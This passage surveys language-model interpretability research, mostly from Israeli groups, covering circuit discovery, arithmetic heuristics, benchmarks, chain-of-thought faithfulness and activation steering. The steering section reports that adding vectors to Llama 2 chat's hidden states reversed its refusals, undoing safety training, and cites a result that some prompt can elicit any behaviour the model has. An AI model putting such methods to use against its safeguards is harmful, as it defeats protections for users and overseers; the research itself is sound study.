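The first two columns give the area under the accuracy curve, in per cent. The method clearly outperforms raw attention, but it leads rollout by only about one point in the second column. Most of the benefit comes from multiplying relevance by the gradient. When the researchers used only the last layer, the method still assigned 78.3% of pixels correctly. It also did best on film reviews, where they compared the highest-scoring words with the passages that people had marked as reasons for the verdict.

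Scoring maps against outlines and marked passages favours maps that agree with people. If a model recognised boats by the surrounding water, an accurate map would score badly. Removing pixels tests the model itself, but the resulting images are unlike those it was trained on. A follow-up, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), extends the work to other kinds of transformer, including ones that combine images and text.

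### Direct and indirect effects

Assigning credit to components raises a similar problem, because a component can be active without affecting the answer. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted a method from the study of cause and effect. Belinkov was one of three authors who contributed equally. Another author was at Tel Aviv University, and the rest were at Harvard and Salesforce.

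Their analogy is a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. If the aspirin also affects the disease, the drug has both a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug, and an attention head or part of a hidden state can be the mediator.

The researchers applied this to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. Their measure of bias, y, is the ratio of the two, here 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

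total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find how much of this passes through one component, they changed the input and the component separately:

direct effect = y(man, with the component as it was for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with the component as it would be for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

Suppose the sentence still says "nurse", but giving one attention head the value it would have for "man" raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28. That head's indirect effect is then 1. A researcher can run the same sentence with and without this change, whereas researchers in a drug trial can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Causal tracing, the method behind ROME, later measured indirect effects in a similar way.

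Across 2,873 sentences about professions, the average total effect was 112 in small GPT-2 and 225 in the largest version. It was 0.12 in an untrained model, so the bias comes from training. Most of the effect came from professions stereotyped as female, which averaged 129 in small GPT-2, compared with 15 for those stereotyped as male.

The effects were concentrated in a small part of the model. On a second set of sentences, which tested whom a pronoun refers to, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing them all. On the professions, changing about 4% of the individual numbers in the hidden states was enough. (Vig and colleagues call these numbers neurons, but they are not the MLP units described earlier.)

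The separate effects of the attention heads added up to roughly their joint effect, but in small GPT-2 the separate effects of the numbers in the hidden states added up to only 4.0, compared with a joint effect of 112.3. Testing these numbers one at a time would miss nearly all of their joint effect.

Some of these findings were specific to GPT-2. The effects in its hidden states were strongest in the embeddings and the first layer, but none of the five other models had quite the same pattern.

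### From components to circuits

A list of important components doesn't show how they work together. A circuit also includes the connections, or edges, along which one component's output reaches another. Llama 3.1 8B has about a million edges, so testing each with its own intervention would be slow. A method called edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients instead:

effect of an edge ≈ (its value on a changed input − its value on the original input) · gradient

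The changed input might be the same sentence with different names. The estimate is good only if the output responds roughly linearly to the edge. In 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced EAP-IG, a variant that improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. Researchers then average the scores over many examples and keep the highest-scoring edges. *CircuitKIT* (2026) brings together thirteen such procedures in one software library.

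A circuit may still be hard to interpret if its parts are whole heads or neurons that serve several purposes. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) builds circuits from interpretable features instead. Belinkov is a co-author, and most of the others were at Northeastern University or MIT. In SHIFT, one application of the method, a person looks at the features a classifier uses and turns off those irrelevant to its task, which helps the classifier generalise. Someone who wants to detect professions, for example, could turn off features for gender. The researchers also automatically found thousands of circuits for behaviours they had not specified in advance.

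A component may also matter at one token position and not at another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) accounts for position, and the arithmetic study below shows why this can matter.

### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it tested do arithmetic in a way that falls between following a general procedure, such as subtracting column by column, and memorising answers. The models were Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, and the prompts were ones such as "226 − 68 =", in which every number is a single token. All four authors were at the Technion, and one was also at Northeastern.

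To find the circuit, the researchers ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component at one position with its output from an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =". The component mattered if the probability of the correct answer, 158, fell or that of 38, the answer to the other sum, rose. In Llama 3 8B, this method identified a few attention heads, the first MLP layer and the MLP layers in the second half of the model. The first MLP layer mattered at the numbers and the operator, and the later ones at the equals sign.

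The resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, meaning it reproduced 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything else with average values. The circuit kept every MLP layer and left out only attention heads, which made a high score easier to reach. A narrower test gives more convincing evidence, because it found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough to keep faithfulness high.

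Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. In "226 − 68 =", the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Neurons in the first MLP layer add information about each number. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68.
2. Three attention heads copy information to the equals sign, one from 226, one from the minus sign and one from 68.
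3. In the later MLP layers, neurons that match the sum make certain answers more likely. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range.

The neuron in layer 24 doesn't require the exact answer, since the rough size of the two numbers is enough to place the result in its range. Other neurons respond to a result's last digit or to its remainder after division. In a simplified version with three such rules, each adding one point to the answers that fit, 158 comes out ahead:

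| Rule | 155 | 158 | 168 | 188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The real model combines many more rules, of varying strength. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their program for matching neurons with rules found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. A neuron matched a rule if the rule applied to at least 60% of the sums the neuron promoted most.

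To check that the rules affect the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums that the rule covered, and by less on other sums. This partial drop makes sense if several rules support each answer. The researchers then took each sum separately and switched off neurons whose rules applied to it. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both early and late in training.

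The account explains the model's mistakes less well. On average, more of these neurons matched the sums Llama got wrong than the sums it got right, so a shortage of matching rules doesn't explain the errors. The neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower on the sums it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of rules themselves, after looking at the neurons. Their list includes many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, which makes it easier for a neuron to match one. They also warn that a model that splits numbers into single digits might work differently, since column-by-column methods depend on separate digits. All these sums required an immediate answer, with no written working.

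### Scoring the methods

Researchers often test a new method on examples they chose themselves. In *The quest for the right mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, including Belinkov, complain that most studies in the field use ad hoc evaluations, which makes progress hard to measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) try to fix this with *MIB*, a benchmark with one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables inside hidden states.

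The four tasks are two-number arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions, and indirect object identification. In the last, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Four of the five models are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth, InterpBench, was trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check their results against it.

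The circuit track measures faithfulness with

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the right answer's score minus the score of the answer to a changed input. When m is measured for the circuit, everything outside the circuit takes the values it would have on the changed input. For the empty circuit, every component takes those values. If m is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit, f is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

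MIB calculates f for nine sizes of circuit, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarises the results with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of f, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit that leaves out components that work against the right answer can outperform the full model, which raises CPR but worsens CMD. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help with a task, and CMD to explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

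Among the established methods, EAP-IG was generally the best at finding circuits. On the indirect object identification task, its circuit-model distance (CMD, where lower is better) was between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with around 0.7 for random circuits.

The second track tests whether a method can isolate a variable, such as the continent of a city. The method first converts the hidden state into features and picks those that should carry the variable. The test then replaces those features with the ones from a run on another city. If the prompt is about Paris and the replacements come from Tokyo, the model should now place Paris in Asia. The track includes RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

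The best established method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns from labelled examples how to rotate the hidden state so that a few dimensions carry the variable. SAE features did worse than DAS, and mostly no better than choosing among the original numbers in the hidden state. With Llama on the continent questions, for example, DAS produced the expected change in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the original numbers and 64% for SAE features.

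### A competition without a clear winner

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One entry averaged the scores of several existing methods and achieved the best CPR in most of the settings where its team tested it. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2, for example, it scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. However, the team ran it only on the two smallest language models.

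The Technion's entry, by Nikankin, Belinkov and others, did especially well on CMD. It discarded edges that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help. Arad and Belinkov, who co-authored the entry, also helped organise the competition, although the organisers scored all entries on data that entrants could not see.

The improvements in CMD were mostly small, partly because the existing methods left little room for improvement. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2, the Technion entry lowered the score from 0.03 to 0.02. On multiple-choice questions with Llama, it had a better CPR than EAP-IG (1.22 compared with 1.05) but a much worse CMD (0.45 compared with 0.14). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best and that the best choice seems to depend on the metric.

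A single team entered two methods for finding variables, both of which added non-linear steps to DAS. The methods raised the success rate on Llama's continent questions from 75% to 83–84%. Such a flexible method may create a variable that the model doesn't use, much as a powerful probe can memorise labels. Arad and colleagues therefore want further checks before anyone treats the result as a discovery about the model.

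### One task, several circuits

Even a circuit with a high score may not correspond to a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by deliberately mixing two tasks. Geva's two co-authors are at George Mason University in Virginia. One task was addition. The other was to recall which object was in which box, after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C". The researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that contained 5% of the edges:

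| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Nearly all of its edges also appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits, so it probably combines two mechanisms, which cannot be inferred from its faithfulness.

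The same thing could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. One-way transfer is weaker evidence of different mechanisms, because one mechanism may include the other. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that object but 0.27 on the eighth. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' earlier finding that models use several methods to retrieve items from a list.

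To address this, the researchers calculate how much each edge contributes to each example, group examples with similar patterns, and then find a circuit for each group. The grouping separated different tasks perfectly. It also mostly separated the two variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and in four of those pairs the new circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed some boundary between variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Within a task, the researchers also supplied the number of variants, which someone with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know.

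The arithmetic study is a smaller example of the problem. Nikankin and colleagues started with one circuit for all four operations, but analysed the neurons separately for each operation after finding that about 45% of each operation's important neurons were unique to it.

### Does written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but they may have reached the answer in another way. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this called FUR. Two of the four authors, including Belinkov, were at the Technion, and the other two were at the University of Utah.

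FUR trains the model to unlearn the information in one reasoning step instead of editing the written text, while a constraint limits other changes. Suppose a model says that Venus is the hottest planet and mentions its thick atmosphere. The researchers would make it unlearn the statement about the atmosphere, then ask again without letting it reason in writing. If the answer changes to Mercury, the step counts as faithful. The whole chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer.

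Tutek and colleagues tested the unlearning of reasoning steps on four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning important steps often changed the answer, and the reasoning models wrote afterwards supported different answers too. The steps that mattered most by this test were often not the ones people found plausible.

A changed answer is good evidence that the model relied on the information, if the unlearning did no wider damage. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning often suppresses knowledge without removing it, as the erasure studies found, and the model may have several independent reasons for its answer. Longer chains also have more chances to pass, because a chain passes if unlearning any one step changes the answer.

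FUR is also limited to cases where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out. This excludes questions that a model can answer only by working through them, where the reasoning probably matters most. FUR is therefore better at showing whether a chain reflects what the model has stored than whether the model used the chain to reach its answer.

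Other tests change the text or the prompt. Some hide the reasoning from the model and measure how much its answer changes. Others add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions using it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined whether all these tests measure the same property by training models to do better on one metric and then measuring the others. Tests that change the text and tests that change the model's parameters were related, but improvement did not carry over equally in both directions. The thesis concludes that the metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should not treat them as interchangeable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures gave divergent results on the same data.

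At least one faithfulness metric can rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one of which was more faithful by an outside standard. That model supposedly relied more on its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning should have changed its answers more than the other model's, but it changed them less. Other metrics in the same paper ranked the two models correctly.

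That outside standard was itself based on the models' written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes such standards, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. So the evidence doesn't show that all these metrics fail, but a good score on one of them is weak evidence of faithfulness in general. A firmer comparison would require a model whose reasoning is already known, just as InterpBench provides models whose circuits are known.

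## Can a model be steered from the inside, and at what cost?

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs and leaves its weights alone. In the simplest case, a researcher picks a layer and adds a fixed vector r, multiplied by a strength c, to the hidden state:

h_new = h + c · r

In the three-token example used earlier for vocabulary projection, a hidden state of (2, 1) gave "Marvel" a probability of 73% and "Paris" 0.5%. If r is (−1, 0), the direction of "Paris", adding it with a strength of 1 raises "Paris" to only 3.5%, but a strength of 3 raises it to 67%. A negative strength lowers the probability of "Paris". When researchers add the vector at an earlier layer, the later layers also transform it, so its effect is harder to predict.

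The steering vector can be a difference between two averages, an SAE feature or a trained vector. Its strength matters as much as its direction. At the highest strength, the unanswerability direction that Lavi and colleagues found made models decline nearly every question.

### One vector can carry a whole task

A language model given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" answers "Yellow". It learns the rule from two examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tests whether the model compresses the examples into a single vector and then applies that vector to the new word. Hendel and Globerson were at Tel Aviv University, and Geva was at Google DeepMind.

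They ran the model twice to separate the two steps. In the first run, they gave it the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved the hidden state at the final arrow in a middle layer. They called this saved state the task vector. In the second run, they gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector, rather than adding the vector to it. The second run contained no examples, so any knowledge of the rule had to come from the vector.

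The experiments covered 18 tasks, such as translating French words and naming capitals, and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With the vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without the vector or the examples, they reached only 10–20%.

In a harder test, the researchers left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector for another:

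| Task in the examples | Task in the vector | Accuracy on the first task, no vector | Accuracy on the second task, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter (a → b) | Upper case (a → A) | 92% | 77% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The later layers could still attend to the examples, but the models mostly followed the vector. Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary gave some hint of what they contained. For translation from French, the top ten tokens in LLaMA 13B included "English", which was not in the prompt, but also "Mason" and "Santi".

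Hendel and colleagues tested only tasks with single-token answers, and they note that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. They don't explain how the model builds the vector, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the examples.

### A theory of the trade-off

A task vector sets up the job the model is about to do. Safety steering has to change one behaviour and leave everything else intact. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, worked out how much of the rest it damages. All six authors, including Shashua, are at the Hebrew University. (The first author is Yotam Wolf, not Tel Aviv's Lior Wolf.)

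The behaviour score b is the probability of an aligned answer, such as refusing a harmful request, minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability that the model answers an ordinary question correctly.

The model receives a vector of the same strength c at each of several layers. Together these vectors change the final hidden state by some amount δ. The theory makes three assumptions about δ:

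1. Its length is proportional to the strength, λc, as long as c is small.
2. On questions that concern the behaviour, it favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one, by at least Δ per unit of length.
3. On unrelated questions, it has no preference for right or wrong answers. Its effects on the T most likely tokens are random, with variance σ².

The result for behaviour follows from the second assumption. Let R be the probability of misaligned answers divided by that of aligned ones, which makes the behaviour score (1 − R)/(1 + R). Softmax exponentiates the token scores, so steering multiplies R by e^(−Δλc) or less. If the model starts at R₀, with a score of b₀, then

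b ≥ (1 − R₀e^(−Δλc)) / (1 + R₀e^(−Δλc)) = tanh(Δλc/2 + artanh b₀)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is nearly straight in the middle. For small c, the bound is approximately

b₀ + (1 − b₀²) · (Δλ/2) · c

which grows linearly with the strength. (The theorem as printed leaves out the ½, but the proof ends with it.)

On an unrelated question, steering raises some wrong answers relative to the right one and lowers others. Suppose two wrong answers each have probability q, and steering multiplies one by e^x and the other by e^(−x). Their combined weight becomes

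q(e^x + e^(−x)) ≈ q(2 + x²)

The terms in x cancel and the square remains. Since x is proportional to c, the weight of the wrong answers grows with c². The full result is

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε)(1 + (λσβ)²c²/2))

P₀ is the helpfulness without steering, and ε is the probability of all tokens outside the top T. β depends on the question, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how loose the bound is. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, because the vector may raise or lower the probability of the right answer relative to all the others.

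### A worked example

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 75% of the time, so b₀ is −0.5, and answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly. Let Δλ be 2 and λσβ be 0.4, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to real models. Treating both bounds as exact, with α = 1 and ε = 0, gives a behaviour score of tanh(c − 0.55) and a helpfulness of 0.8/(1 + 0.016c²):

| Strength c | Behaviour score | Helpfulness |
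|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 64% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 40% |

Raising the strength from 0 to 2 achieves nearly all of the possible improvement and lowers helpfulness by five points. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowers helpfulness by another 11 points with almost no further improvement, so the useful range in this case ends at around 2.

The improvement from steering can also start later, because steering is least efficient when a model behaves worst. If the model had given misaligned answers 99.5% of the time, its score would still be −0.57 at a steering strength of 2, and it would need a strength of about 3 to reach 0.34.

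The example is more precise than the theory behind it. The second result gives an upper bound on helpfulness, so it proves that strong steering does damage but not that weak steering is harmless. With an α of 0.5, the bound for this model would be 89% at zero strength, well above its actual helpfulness of 80%. Because of the cancellation, average helpfulness probably declines slowly at first, but the probability of the right answer to any single question can fall immediately.

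### What happened in Llama

Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements. They steered the chat version, which already did both, in the opposite direction. To compute each steering vector, they took 128 pairs of contrasting prompts and found the direction along which the hidden states within pairs differed most.

The behaviour scores followed S-shaped curves, and a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn them from negative to positive in every case, including the chat model. Anyone who can change a model's hidden states can therefore use steering to undo its safety training.

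The researchers measured helpfulness with multiple-choice questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science. The probability of the right answer was highest near zero steering strength and fell roughly as a parabola on both sides. They considered the loss still acceptable at a strength of 2.5. At high strengths, the probability approached 25%, the same as guessing among four answers. The chat model's performance on programming problems also peaked near zero strength.

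The results agree with the theory less closely than the curves suggest. Fitting the curves gave values of 0.5 to 3 for Δλ, but measuring it directly from hidden states gave only 0.1 to 0.4. In the tests on harmful requests, the model always chose its most likely next token, so its answer to each request switched abruptly from one kind to the other. The curve is smooth because the switch happened at different steering strengths for different requests. It shows an average over requests, whereas the theorem describes a gradual change in the probability of a single answer.

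Wolf and colleagues also derive a guarantee that, for any prompt, a strong enough vector makes an aligned answer almost certain, provided the vector perfectly separates aligned from misaligned answers. When they allow for some misclassified answers, the bound holds only up to a certain strength, and stronger steering may no longer help. They think fine-tuning may preserve helpfulness better because it makes many small changes instead of one large step. However, fine-tuning doesn't let a user adjust the strength for each request.

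They contrast the guarantee with their group's earlier paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), which is about models that nobody modifies as they run. It proves, within its framework, that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, however small, some prompts will bring that behaviour out, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore can't protect a model against every hostile prompt. The theorem shows that such prompts exist, but not that they are easy to find.

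### Steering against prompting

A user who only wants a model to write about something can ask it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with this kind of prompting in *AxBench*, a benchmark built mostly at Stanford. They took 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and steered the models towards each concept while they responded to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response a score from 0 to 2 for including the concept, another for following the instruction and a third for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

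They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text, measured by AUC. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE features | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

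ReFT-r1, the benchmark's own method, trains one direction to do both jobs. Every other steering method performed far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. Stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions with every steering method, the same kind of side effect that the Hebrew University group measured with exam questions.

The linear probe is nearly the best detector but one of the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept evidently doesn't always produce it. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by how well the features detected each concept, detection improved greatly but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

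### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. All three were at the Technion, and Mueller was also at Northeastern. They distinguish features that respond to a word in the input from features that make the model write it. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model responds to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly instead of "primary", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 makes the model more likely to write "hair". When they amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

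To find features of the second kind, they amplify each feature once while the model reads "In my experience,". They take the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most according to vocabulary projection, and find the one the model now ranks highest. For that token,

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) · probability

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. In Gemma 2, features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers, while features in the first half mainly detected input. Few features both detected input and had high output scores, and these tended to produce associated words. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

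On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these results for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, new run with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

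Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. That is true relative to the scores AxBench reported, but their own run without feature selection already scored higher than those. Compared with that run, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

The comparison with other methods is also biased towards the selected features, because selection removes the concepts whose features steer badly, while the scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. Someone who needs one of the removed concepts has to find another vector. The result is still useful because it shows that much of the poor performance came from features that were unlikely to affect the output.

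Other researchers have since looked for different ways to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best strategy and suggests adding features that point in a similar direction to a probe. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use a feature's closeness to other features to predict how much strength it needs, without running the model. The rank correlation was at most 0.55. On Qwen3-8B, the method could predict whether a feature would steer the model but not how much strength it would need.

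### Groups of neurons

SNMF, a method from Tel Aviv University, builds features from neurons that are active together instead of using SAEs. Shafran and colleagues tested its features on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B by steering the models as they continued the prompt "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each. A judge scored how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and they kept the best result for each feature.

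SNMF features beat SAE features in every layer the researchers tested. According to the paper's abstract, they also beat difference in means, but according to the results section, they only often matched or exceeded it. The researchers suggest that averages, especially in early layers, pick up unrelated concepts that happen to occur in the example texts.

These results can't be compared directly with AxBench. The models were not instruction-tuned, so the test didn't score instruction following, where strong steering does much of its damage. The SAE features were also a random sample, and the Technion results suggest that many of them would have steered poorly. A fair comparison would first select the SAE features by output score.

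### Has steering caught up?

Two papers from 2026 narrow the gap between steering and prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), of the Technical University of Denmark, thought SAE features had done badly on AxBench partly because their labels were wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, they relabelled features by checking which were active on Stack Exchange posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and chose a strength for each feature separately. The features then steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

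Jørgensen and Hansen used the Technion output score as one of their filters and found that it helped only modestly. Even without it, their features steered better than random ones. Accurate labels may therefore matter more than the output score. But prompting also did better with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so part of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product.

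*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead studies how a prompt changes a model's hidden states and tries to reproduce that change. Its method still adds a single direction, but uses the hidden state at each token to estimate how strongly to add it. The method outperformed existing steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and at making a model adopt a persona. Prompting remained better on IFEval, a test with more complex instructions that a single direction could not fully represent.

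## How are these groups connected to the international alignment community?

The alignment community is a loose network of researchers, non-profits, funders and company teams that try to make AI systems do what people intend. Many of them worry that a future system could cause a catastrophe. The Israeli groups came to interpretability from NLP, and Belinkov had been publishing on it for about five years before he began to receive funding from this network. The best-documented ties date from 2022 onwards and mostly involve Belinkov and Geva.

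### Why are there two interpretability communities?

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argue that the people who study the insides of language models are divided more by culture than by method. They distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The last column of this table applies each meaning to research from the earlier sections:

| Meaning | What it covers | Israeli work that fits |
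|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | Causal tracing, attention knockout, the arithmetic circuit |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals | Also probes and vocabulary projection |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the community that grew up around the term | Little, if any |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research | All of it |

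Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, when he was studying image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect a prediction and which many researchers had begun to distrust. The distinction made sense in image research, but NLP researchers were already studying neurons, attention heads and hidden states, and Belinkov had discussed internal "mechanisms" in his 2018 thesis. When the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they continued the methods and goals of an existing field.

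But their culture was new. Many people joined them from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed language models might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops and on two forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some in the alignment community opposed publishing at all because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this research existed, and alignment researchers may have mistaken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

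Sorting papers by culture led to some odd results. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, counted activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another, as mechanistic. He credited the technique to the ROME paper but classed the paper itself as non-mechanistic, although it uses activation patching to choose where to edit a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two papers from 2020, one of them the gender bias study by Vig and colleagues. Belinkov, who comes from the NLP community, co-wrote both that study and ROME, and so helped develop one of the other community's standard tools.

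Belinkov also complained about the split. In 2023 he called a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling models through their hidden states "important work", but said it failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. In another post that year, he asked mechanistic researchers to submit their papers to NLP conferences, even if they disagreed with other approaches, because "engagement through common conferences would help the community grow".

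Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral observers, since both later wrote the actionability paper with Geva and several current and former Technion researchers. But they discussed their account with people on both sides, including Belinkov, Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe how the division began to fade. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars for it, so NLP researchers had good reasons to adopt the name. Belinkov and Geva have both done so. MIB, a benchmark Belinkov helped create, has the term in its title, as does a survey of causal methods listed on the Technion's *Yonatan Belinkov* page. These incentives probably explain part of the change, but much of the work also fits the technical meaning of the term.

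### Who pays?

The clearest financial tie is to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In April 2022 it recommended $16,604,737 for alignment projects. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, six of them under interpretability. Those six include David Bau of Northeastern University and Belinkov, the only recipient at an Israeli institution.

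His share is not public. An equal split among the 24 would be about $690,000 each, but nothing suggests the shares were equal, and the list may not be complete.

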